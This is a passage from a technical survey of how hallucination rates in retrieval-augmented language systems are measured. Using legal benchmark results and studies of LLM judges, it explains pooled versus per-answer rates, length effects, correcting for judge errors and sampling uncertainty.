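| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level rate | GDPR: answers with a hallucination | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claim-level rate | Civil code: answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% (3.5%) | 29.5% (20.8%) | 6.1 | 17.9% (5.0%) | 45.8% (24.4%) |
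| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% (3.3%) | 20.1% (20.8%) | 6.4 | 16.4% (6.6%) | 41.1% (27.9%) |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% (2.3%) | 30.9% (14.7%) | 6.9 | 4.1% (4.4%) | 15.5% (20.8%) |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% (0.9%) | 20.1% (10.7%) | 7.5 | 1.2% (6.1%) | 8.3% (16.6%) |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% (3.4%) | 48.3% (24.1%) | 5.7 | 11.2% (8.8%) | 32.1% (27.9%) |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% (2.6%) | 21.5% (10.7%) | 4.0 | 4.7% (6.8%) | 13.7% (20.2%) |
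| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% (2.5%) | 20.1% (11.4%) | 4.3 | 3.3% (4.4%) | 9.5% (14.8%) |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% (1.5%) | 36.2% (5.3%) | 6.2 | 4.9% (6.3%) | 22.0% (20.8%) |

Das and colleagues report the claim-level rate as a per-answer mean, although they define it as the share of all generated claims that are hallucinated, which sounds like a pooled rate. The published figures come with standard deviations across answers and match averages over questions in the benchmark paper.

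### Why some strict rates are higher than the broad ones

A contradicted claim is one kind of hallucinated claim, so a strict rate should never exceed the corresponding broad rate. But the strict rate is higher in five of the 16 claim-level comparisons and five of the 16 response-level ones. For BM25 + GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict claim-level rate is five times the broad one.

The definition of hallucination in Das and colleagues' benchmark paper probably explains this. The paper's "hallucination" column, which matches all 16 broad claim-level rates, uses the RAGChecker definition described earlier, which counts a claim only if neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer supports it. The broad count therefore leaves out a claim that contradicts the reference answer but has support from a passage, or that contradicts one passage but agrees with another. A count of contradictions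 could include such a claim.

The judge is also poor at recognizing contradictions. Das and colleagues' benchmark paper tested RefChecker, the claim checker that RAGChecker relies on, against an expert's labels for 838 claims. On the GDPR claims, 2.6% of its contradiction labels were right, and it found one of the seven real contradictions. On the civil code claims, 24.2% of its contradiction labels were right, and it found eight of the 24 real contradictions. Most of the claims counted in the strict rates may therefore be false alarms.

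Ru and colleagues count self-knowledge (claims that only the reference answer supports) separately from hallucination, so the broad rates are also lower than a faithfulness evaluation would give. On the GDPR, BM25 + GPT-4 has a hallucination rate of 2.9% and a self-knowledge rate of 4.7%, so the passages fail to support 7.6% of its claims. For BM25 + Llama3-8B, the figures are 4.6% and 2.1%, for a total of 6.7%. GPT-4 hallucinates less by the study's definition but is slightly less faithful to the passages, because it added more correct information that wasn't in them.

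The response-level rates appear to use the same narrow count. A lawyer who wants every claim to appear in the passages would probably reject more answers than the table suggests. The rates are still useful for studying the effects of length, clustering and averaging, which arise under any definition of hallucination.

### The distribution and the pooled rates

Das and colleagues also published the number of hallucinated claims in each answer. The four counts in the table below are the numbers of answers with none, one, two, and three or more. The pooled rates are new calculations, dividing the total number of hallucinated claims by the product of the number of answers and their average length. They are approximate because the published lengths are rounded.

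| System | GDPR: answers with 0, 1, 2, 3+ | GDPR: hallucinated claims | GDPR: pooled rate | Civil code: answers with 0, 1, 2, 3+ | Civil code: hallucinated claims | Civil code: pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 105, 27, 13, 4 | 67 | 4.2% | 91, 33, 23, 21 | 154 | 15.0% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 119, 21, 7, 2 | 43 | 2.9% | 99, 30, 12, 27 | 153 | 14.2% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 103, 32, 11, 3 | 63 | 3.1% | 142, 23, 0, 3 | 32 | 2.8% |
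| BM25 + GPT-5 | 119, 15, 11, 4 | 51 | 1.9% | 154, 11, 1, 2 | 20 | 1.6% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 77, 38, 20, 14 | 127 | 9.3% | 114, 29, 19, 6 | 89 | 9.3% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 117, 28, 2, 2 | 38 | 4.3% | 145, 18, 3, 2 | 30 | 4.5% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 119, 27, 3, 0 | 33 | 3.2% | 152, 10, 6, 0 | 22 | 3.0% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 95, 32, 13, 9 | 97 | 6.9% | 131, 23, 7, 7 | 71 | 6.8% |

On the civil code, the order of the two GPT-4 systems depends on which average is used. BM25 + GPT-4 has a higher mean hallucination rate per answer than E5 + GPT-4 (4.1% vs. 3.3%) but a slightly lower pooled rate (about 2.8% vs. 3.0%). By the covariance formula, the shorter answers from BM25 + GPT-4 tended to have a higher share of hallucinated claims. Neither gap is large, and with only 32 and 22 hallucinated claims, chance could easily account for the order.

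E5 + GPT-5, by contrast, has higher pooled rates than per-answer means on both laws, so its longer answers were worse. One of its civil code answers contained nine hallucinated claims, and pooling gives such an answer much more weight.

Across all eight systems and both laws, 61% of the hallucinated answers had exactly one hallucinated claim. This supports Das and colleagues' conclusion that isolated errors are more common than thoroughly unreliable answers.

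### The effect of length

On the GDPR, the two GPT-4 systems hallucinate at almost the same rate per claim, 2.9% with BM25 and 3.0% with E5. But 30.9% of the BM25 system's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 20.1% of the E5 system's. The BM25 system writes 13.5 claims per answer, nearly twice the E5 system's 6.9, so each answer has more chances to contain a hallucination.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if errors are independent, meaning that one hallucinated claim doesn't make another more or less likely. If each claim has probability $p$ of being hallucinated, it is free of hallucination with probability $1-p$. All $m$ claims in an answer are free of hallucination with probability $(1-p)^m$, so the probability of at least one hallucination is

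$$R = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

This gives $1 - 0.971^{13.5}$, or about 33%, for the BM25 system and $1 - 0.970^{6.9}$, or about 19%, for the E5 system. Both predictions are within about two points of the observed rates, so answer length explains nearly all of the difference between the two systems.

A low claim-level rate can be misleading because many answers may still contain a hallucination. By the same formula, if 3% of claims are hallucinated, 26% of ten-claim answers and 46% of twenty-claim answers would contain at least one. Keeping that share below 5% for ten-claim answers would require a claim-level rate of about 0.5%.

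This doesn't make the shorter answers better. A reader who needed two E5 answers to get as many claims as one BM25 answer would have about a 36% chance of meeting at least one hallucination, assuming the two answers are independent. The longer BM25 answers also covered more of what the questions called for. According to Das and colleagues' benchmark paper, they included 77.7% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 63.2% for the E5 answers.

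A system can therefore reduce its response-level rate by leaving things out. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The faithful answer gives only the correct year, while the unfaithful one adds the construction time and the numbers of iron parts and rivets, none of which are in the evidence. Leaving out the extra details improves the answer here, but a response-level rate would also fall if the system omitted details that the reader needed. With the model Qwen3-8B, Jia and colleagues' training method reduced the share of hallucinated answers to 21.2%, compared with 32.0% for the best earlier method. The average number of claims per answer would help show how much of that gain came from shorter answers.

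Longer answers can also have a higher error rate per claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, without giving it documents. External sources supported 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies but only 90.5% in 500-word ones, seemingly mainly because the model ran out of things it knew well. When it divided the same number of words between two topics instead of writing about one, the supported share rose by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A retrieval-augmented system might similarly run out of relevant passages, though the experiment didn't test that.

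### When errors cluster

The independence formula greatly overestimates the share of answers containing a hallucination for BM25 + Llama3-8B on the civil code. With a claim-level rate of 17.9% and 6.1 claims per answer, it predicts 70%, but the observed share is 45.8%. Using the pooled rate of 15.0% lowers the prediction only to 63%.

The hallucinated claims were concentrated in fewer answers than the formula assumes. The 77 hallucinated answers contained 154 hallucinated claims, an average of two each. E5 + GPT-4 on the GDPR had 33 hallucinated claims in 30 answers, so its errors were almost as spread out as possible. It is the only one of the 16 cases where the observed rate is higher than the rate predicted from the per-answer mean.

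Much of the clustering on the civil code follows the type of question. The benchmark has questions for legal experts, civil officers and citizens. BM25 + Llama3-8B had a claim-level rate of 6.0% on the expert questions, 36.3% on the officer questions and 37.9% on the citizen questions. If answers had the same average length in each group, applying the formula to each group separately and combining the results gives a prediction of about 55%. The mixture of easy and hard questions therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between 70% and 45.8%.

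Poor retrieval may be why some groups were so much harder. Das and colleagues report the share of the reference answers' claims that appeared in the retrieved passages. On the civil code, it was about 65% for BM25 with Llama3-8B or Mixtral-8x7B and about 90% for BM25 with GPT-4 or GPT-5. BM25 searches before the model writes anything, so the choice of model shouldn't affect the passages. Something else must have differed between the runs, and the two weaker models apparently had worse evidence. Both also had very high hallucination rates on the officer and citizen questions with BM25, but not with E5. Their poor results on the civil code are therefore probably due in part to retrieval.

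Other studies have found little sign that errors cluster because one leads to the next. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighboring facts, and Ding and colleagues found no clear dependence between successive sentences in VeriGray. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o continue biographies after a deliberately false first sentence. Sources supported 91.2% of the later facts, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.

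These results don't rule out the kind of clustering seen in the legal study. The correlation compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so it detects runs of errors within an answer but not whether some answers are much worse than others.

### Different users and different questions

Das and colleagues conclude that questions associated with legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those for officers or citizens, but their response-level rates only weakly support this. Each cell lists the rates for experts, officers and citizens, in that order.

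| System | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 30.8%, 31.2%, 20.0% | 26.2%, 72.4%, 80.0% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 28.9%, 19.5%, 0% | 20.4%, 75.9%, 71.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 34.6%, 31.2%, 20.0% | 10.7%, 31.0%, 17.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 23.1%, 23.4%, 0% | 11.7%, 3.5%, 2.9% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 44.2%, 54.6%, 35.0% | 35.9%, 31.0%, 22.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 11.5%, 27.3%, 25.0% | 18.5%, 13.8%, 0% |
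| E5 + GPT-4 | 23.1%, 20.8%, 10.0% | 10.7%, 13.8%, 2.9% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 38.5%, 42.9%, 5.0% | 31.1%, 6.9%, 5.7% |

Citizen questions had a lower rate than expert questions in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Officer questions had a higher rate than expert questions in nine of the 16, close to an even split. Most of the cases where officer questions had a much lower rate come from the two BM25 systems with poor retrieval on the civil code. Answer length could also matter, because a citizen's question about a single fact may need only a short answer.

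The study also sorts questions by type. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as that the GDPR requires companies to submit assessments to a public registry. BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B hallucinated in all five of its answers to false-premise questions on the civil code, and in one of eight on the GDPR. The benchmark has 268 general research questions but only these 13 with false premises, so it can't show much about false-premise questions.

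### The check on expert-written questions

To see whether the results would hold elsewhere, Das and colleagues tested six of the systems, leaving out those with Mixtral-8x7B. A legal expert wrote the 142 test questions by hand, half about the GDPR and half about the civil code. The table compares the shares of answers with a hallucination.

| System | GDPR: benchmark | GDPR: expert-written | Civil code: benchmark | Civil code: expert-written |
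|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |

The Llama systems remained among the worst on the expert-written questions, but the ranking of the GPT systems changed, even though Das and colleagues say that the main trends and the rankings carried over. BM25 + GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the civil code benchmark but tied with E5 + Llama3-8B for the second-highest rate on the expert-written questions. Its claim-level rate rose from 1.2% to 11.8%. E5 + GPT-4 was the best system on both sets of expert-written questions. The benchmark ranking is therefore a poor guide for a law firm choosing between GPT systems.

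Answer length again affects the comparison. BM25 + GPT-4 averaged 13.5 claims per answer on the GDPR benchmark but only 3.8 on the expert-written GDPR questions. Its claim-level hallucination rate was twice as high on the expert-written questions (5.8% versus 2.9%), yet its share of hallucinated answers was lower (18.3% versus 30.9%). An evaluator who saw only the response-level rates would think the system was more reliable on the expert-written questions.

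The expert wrote many more false-premise questions than the benchmark contained. The 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR had a higher response-level rate than general research or factual recall questions for all six systems. The rate was 53.9% for BM25 + Llama3-8B. On the civil code, false-premise questions had the highest rate for only two of the six systems. The evidence that they are especially difficult is therefore fairly good for the GDPR but mixed for the civil code.

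### Which rate to use

The right rate depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Reader | Question | Rate to use |
|---|---|---|
| A developer testing how well a model keeps to its passages | How likely is a claim to be hallucinated? | Pooled rate |
| A manager who wants every user's question to count equally | How much of an average answer is hallucinated? | Per-answer mean |
| A lawyer who will rely on a whole answer | How likely is the answer to contain a hallucination? | Response-level rate, with the average number of claims |
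| An editor who corrects answers before publication | How many corrections will the answers need, and will a few need most of them? | Distribution of hallucinated claims per answer |

On the GDPR benchmark, BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B, BM25 + GPT-5 and E5 + GPT-4 tied at the response level, each with 119 clean answers out of 149. The lawyer in the table would have no reason to prefer one of them on that figure alone. The developer would choose BM25 + GPT-5, which had the lowest pooled rate at 1.9%. The editor would choose E5 + GPT-4, which had 33 hallucinated claims to correct and never more than two in one answer. BM25 + GPT-5 had 51 hallucinated claims because its answers were more than twice as long.

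## Correcting for judge errors and small samples

We calculated the rates so far as if all the judge's labels were correct. But a judge accepts some hallucinated claims and flags some faithful ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. A rate based on a few hundred answers also depends on which questions happened to be in the test.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

If people and a judge label the same claims, an evaluator can calculate three measures of the judge:

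- **Sensitivity** is the share of hallucinated claims that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of faithful claims that the judge accepts.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinated.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the counts needed for all three. The judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim and flagged claims below 0.5. The human labels came from RAGTruth, and a claim counted as hallucinated if it overlapped any text that RAGTruth's annotators had marked.

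| | Judge flagged | Judge accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked as hallucinated | 1,035 | 171 | 1,206 |
| People left unmarked | 1,549 | 4,166 | 5,715 |
| Total | 2,584 | 4,337 | 6,921 |

Sensitivity is 1,035/1,206, or 85.8%. Specificity is 4,166/5,715, or 72.9%. Precision is 1,035/2,584, or 40.1%, so about three in five flags were false alarms. The judge's flags give a hallucination rate of 37.3%, more than twice the 17.4% that people found.

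The threshold of 0.5 was a choice, and other choices give very different rates for the same answers:

| Flag claims with a support probability below | Reported rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29.6% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| 0.50 | 37.3% | 85.8% | 72.9% |
| 0.90 | 47.9% | 91.0% | 61.2% |

Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. If only 5% of claims were hallucinated and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would fall from 40% to 14%. A judge's published precision is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a system with a different hallucination rate.

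### Recovering the true rate

Let $\pi$ be the true hallucination rate, $q$ the rate the judge reports, $s$ its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $s$ of the hallucinated claims and a share $1-c$ of the faithful ones, so

$$q = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as judges. (They measure the share of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.) For the judge above,

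$$\pi = \frac{0.373 + 0.729 - 1}{0.858 + 0.729 - 1} = \frac{0.102}{0.587} = 17.4\%$$

This matches the human rate exactly, but only because $s$ and $c$ came from the same claims. In practice, the evaluator estimates $s$ and $c$ from a small human-labeled sample and applies them to a much larger set.

The formula also shows whether an uncorrected rate is too high or too low. The two kinds of error cancel when the true hallucination rate is $\pi = (1-c)/(2-s-c)$. The judge reports too many hallucinations when the true rate is lower than this, and too few when it is higher. For a judge with 99% specificity and 70% sensitivity, the errors cancel at about 3%, so the judge overstates a 1% hallucination rate and understates a 10% rate.

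The denominator, $s+c-1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mulakkayala and colleagues also had three models label whole answers, with poor results. Llama-3.1-70B flagged about 94% of the answers that people had marked as containing a hallucination, but also 78% of the clean ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.16. Dividing by 0.16 turns a one-point error in the reported rate into an error of about six points in the corrected rate.

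### The cost of the correction

Suppose the judge has labeled $n$ claims, and people have labeled a separate sample with $m_h$ hallucinated claims and $m_f$ faithful ones. Rewritten for hallucinations, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive for the corrected rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_h} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_f}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

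Running the judge on more claims shrinks only the first term. Suppose people label 200 random claims, of which 35 are hallucinated, and the judge labels so many others that the first term is negligible. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 17% plus or minus 10 points. Using only the 200 human labels would give plus or minus 5 points.

The correction removes the bias, but with a judge this weak, the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate vary less than an estimate from human labels alone.

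A method called prediction-powered inference uses the judge more cautiously. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them slightly:

$$\hat\pi = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all claims} - \text{judge's rate in the sample})$$

Suppose people mark 17.5% of the sample as hallucinated, while the judge flags 39.0% of the sample and 37.3% of all claims. The sample apparently has a slightly higher share of hallucinated claims than the full set. With the best value of $\lambda$ for this judge, about 0.36, the estimate falls to 16.9%. The interval is about plus or minus 4.7 points, slightly narrower than with the human labels alone. For a worse judge, $\lambda$ would be closer to zero and the estimate would stay close to the human rate.

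### When the correction does not carry over

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the subject, the style of the answers or the length of the evidence. The first correction still works if a new system hallucinates more or less often, but not if the judge's error rates change. In the Mulakkayala study, the judge's median support probability was 0.971 for claims in summaries and only 0.562 for claims in answers to questions. The second figure is so close to the threshold that error rates pooled across all the tasks probably don't describe question answering well.

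Suppose a second system also has a true rate of 17.4%, but it paraphrases more, and the judge's specificity on its claims is 65% instead of 72.9%. The judge would flag 43.8% of its claims. Correcting that figure with the 72.9% specificity would give 28.5%, so two equally faithful systems would appear to differ by 11 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice biology questions, a test of correctness rather than faithfulness. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. Their raw verdicts put Gemma 12 or 13 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 22 or 33 points, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. Prediction-powered inference with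 separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead as 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends publishing $J$ for each model, with a confidence interval, before using the same judge error rates to correct several models. A large difference in $J$ is a clear warning against doing so, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that the correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ could have been zero, yet the shared correction produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between two models that were practically tied.

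Three other problems can make the correction fail:

- **The reported rate is too low.** If the judge flags a smaller share of claims than its false alarm rate, $1-c$, the formula gives a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing and people confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover those defects from a reported rate of zero.
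- **The units differ.** A sensitivity measured on whole answers can't correct a claim-level rate.
- **The errors in the sample are artificial.** Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested several detectors on hallucinations that a model had written on request. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.996. On three sets of naturally occurring hallucinations, no detector reached 0.70. Planted errors therefore make a judge look more sensitive than it is.

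### Small errors add up over long answers

One false alarm makes a whole answer count as hallucinated. By the independence formula from the previous section, a judge with specificity $c$ wrongly flags a share $1 - c^m$ of fully faithful answers with $m$ claims. With 99% specificity, it flags 1% of faithful claims but $1 - 0.99^{18}$, or about 17%, of fully faithful answers with 18 claims. In the legal study described earlier, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR with keyword search averaged roughly 18 claims. With five claims per answer, the share is about 5%, so the same judge makes longer answers look worse even if nothing in them is wrong. Keeping the share to about 5% for 18 claims would take a specificity of 99.7%.

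Few judges come close to that. Mulakkayala and colleagues used their judge to decide which claims to delete or rewrite, and as a result they edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. With a specificity of 72.9% and the study's average of 8.7 claims per answer, the formula predicts about 93%. The difference is probably because the false alarms were somewhat clustered in the same answers, so more answers were left untouched than if the errors had been independent.

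An evaluator who needs a response-level rate should also measure the judge's error rates on whole answers, because these can't be calculated reliably from its error rates on individual claims.

### How accurate automatic judges are

Tamber and colleagues compared judges on four sets of human-labeled summaries. Each judge either checked a summary claim by claim or read it as a whole. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%.

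| Judge | Average of four sets, by claim | Average of four sets, whole summary | FaithBench, by claim | FaithBench, whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1% | 75.0% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 58.9% | 66.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 71.2% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 55.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110M) | 67.1% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 52.6% |

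The large models did slightly better when judging whole summaries, perhaps because false alarms on single claims add up. The smallest model did better when judging claim by claim, especially on FaithBench. Its whole-summary score there is partly an artifact, because FaithBench used that model's verdicts to pick difficult passages.

FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' own method, gave the best result. It shows the judge nine other summaries of the same passage with their human labels. With o3-mini-high as the judge, it had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 86.7% on FaithBench. But it requires human-labelled summaries of every passage, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a live system.

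These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones generally agree with people more often. *AgenticFinBench* reported 92.3% agreement with experts, but GPT-5 found only 69.3% of the unfaithful sentences in VeriGray. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims and with another on 90.1% to 95.0%, with Gemini 3 Flash at the top of both ranges. Some of the disagreement reflects different standards. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to a stricter view of overstatement.

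Half the claims in each of that audit's samples were ones Gemini had flagged, and half were ones it had accepted. This is an efficient way to find errors of both kinds, but you can't read the judge's sensitivity directly from such a sample. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and people check 50 flagged and 50 accepted claims. They agree with 45 verdicts in each group. Within the sample, the judge caught 45 of 50 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 90%. Across all 1,000 claims, it caught about 90 hallucinations and missed about 90 (10% of the 900 it accepted), so its true sensitivity is about 50%.

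A judge can also get the average right and many individual labels wrong. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluated an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. People gave the answers an average of 1.63 out of 2 for support from the retrieved text, and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.67. But people and GPT-5.4 agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The errors happened to offset each other in this test, but they might not for another system.

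### Tests that leave out the hard cases

Published accuracy figures often exclude cases on which people disagreed. FaithJudge scored 84% without FaithBench's "questionable" and "benign" summaries but about 78% with them.

Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, tested a Ragas-style judge built on GPT-4o against Climate-FEVER, which pairs 1,535 claims with five passages each. They dropped disputed pairs and any pair on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 3,348 of about 7,675 pairs. Even on these easier pairs, the judge correctly classified only 20.6% of the supported claims, compared with 99.7% of the others.

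On a second set of 1,367 expert-labelled answers about climate policy, the same judge erred in the opposite direction. Thulke and colleagues left out answers that the experts had marked "don't know" or "not applicable". The judge agreed with the experts on 86.7% of the rest, but a program that called every answer faithful would have scored about as well, since at least 86% of the answers were faithful. The judge caught only 29.5% of the unfaithful answers. One reason may be its lenient rule, which passed an answer if more than half of its claims had support. Errors in the human labels may also explain some of the disagreement. Their creators called some of them noisy, and when Thulke and colleagues checked a few cases, they sided with the judge more often than with the labels.

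Seo and colleagues split their fact-checking examples into a cleaned set and an ambiguous set. Two annotators who reviewed the cases that models had flagged as suspicious agreed only 52.4% of the time, so a judge's score on the cleaned set is weak evidence of how it would do on cases like these.

Disputed claims can be left out when estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity if the main evaluation drops them by the same rule. But the judge usually labels every claim in the main evaluation, including disputed ones. In that case, the estimates should come from a random sample of all claims, with the number of disputed claims reported.

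### Errors in the human labels

The correction adjusts a judge's rate to match the human labels, so it can't fix mistakes in those labels. RAGTruth, one of the most widely used sources of such labels, contains many mistakes. Yu and colleagues report that when a second team relabeled 408 of its answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865.

They then relabeled the whole evaluation set of 2,675 answers. They used a language model to check each answer against its original label, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases where the model's output differed from the label. The number of answers labeled as containing a hallucination rose by 68%, and 676 answers went from having none to at least one. In one of the missed errors, the source reported 100 people ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer said "100 passengers and 5 crew".

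Where the model agreed with the original label, people rechecked only a random sample of 70 cases, so errors that both the model and the first annotators missed mostly remain. The new labels may therefore favor judges that resemble the model.

The missing labels affect the worked example, which used the original RAGTruth annotations. If a third of the 1,549 false alarms were hallucinations that the annotators had overlooked, the judge's precision would be 60% instead of 40%, and the true hallucination rate would be at least 25% instead of 17.4%.

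*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found a similar problem in two older sets of summaries. After people reconsidered the labels using two models' explanations, GPT-5 Mini's measured accuracy rose by 2.3 and 4.3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.8 and 8.5. Some of the original labels were presumably wrong, though people may also have accepted doubtful verdicts because the explanations sounded confident.

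In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TRIVIA+, single annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The final labels combine up to six votes. Chen and colleagues then deliberately added errors to the labels and measured the apparent accuracy of a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three worked examples in its prompt.

| Labels used to test the judge | Apparent accuracy |
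|---|---|
| Final human labels | 73.8% |
| 15% replaced with the errors of particular annotators | 71.6% |
| 15% replaced with minority votes | 68.4% |
| 15% flipped at random | 65.6% |
| Labels from a language model that was right 74.9% of the time | 93.0% |

Errors in the human labels made the judge look worse than it was. The model's labels made the judge look almost 20 points better, because they came from nearly the same judge, without the worked examples, and the two made mostly the same mistakes. Training on faulty labels had a smaller effect in these tests, lowering a fine-tuned detector's F1 score from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

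### Claims from one answer are not independent

Even with perfect labels, a rate measured on a limited number of answers would vary by chance. The usual formula for this variation assumes independent observations, but claims from one answer share a question, retrieved passages and often a cause of error. If the search returns the wrong document, most of the answer's claims may be wrong.

Let $r$ be the correlation between two claims from the same answer, and suppose every answer has $m$ claims. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single claim's label, the average over one answer has variance

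$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

The term in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of claims by it gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. For 150 answers of 10 claims with $r = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the 1,500 claims are as informative as about 536 independent ones. If 10% of the 1,500 claims are hallucinated, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 points if the claims were independent.

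A correlation of 0.2 is realistic for a system with clustered errors. In the legal study by Das and colleagues, the counts for keyword search with Llama3-8B on the civil code imply an $r$ of about 0.2, assuming every answer has the average length. For vector search with GPT-4 on the GDPR, where hallucinations were spread almost evenly, $r$ is about zero.

When claims within an answer are correlated, adding answers helps more than lengthening them. Doubling the answers to 300 would raise the equivalent number of independent claims to 1,071. The original 150 answers could never be equivalent to more than $150/0.2 = 750$ independent claims, however many claims they contained.

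### Resampling whole answers

Real answers differ in length, and $r$ is hard to estimate precisely. The bootstrap avoids both problems by resampling whole answers:

1. Draw 150 answers at random from the 150 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the rate from all the claims in the drawn answers.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
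4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If several answers share something, such as a source passage, the evaluator should resample them together as a group. FaithBench has ten summaries of each passage, so the evaluator should resample its 750 summaries as 75 groups, one for each passage.

The same procedure can include uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviews of a paper made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers, generated a new sensitivity and specificity consistent with their human-labeled sample of 164 pairs, and applied the correction. Their interval reflects both the choice of papers and the uncertainty from checking the judge on only 164 pairs. The correction still assumes that the judge was equally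 accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

### Variation between runs

Repeating the same evaluation can give a different rate. Yu and colleagues ran their pipeline three times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, and still got slightly different results, with a mean F1 score of 0.779 and a standard deviation of 0.014. Changing the judge had a larger effect. On the 408 relabeled answers, replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised sensitivity from 71.8% to 98.3% and lowered precision from 84.5% to 80.8%. Since a reported rate equals the true rate times sensitivity divided by precision, the reported response-level rate would be 85% of the true rate with GPT-4o mini and 122% with GLM-4.7.

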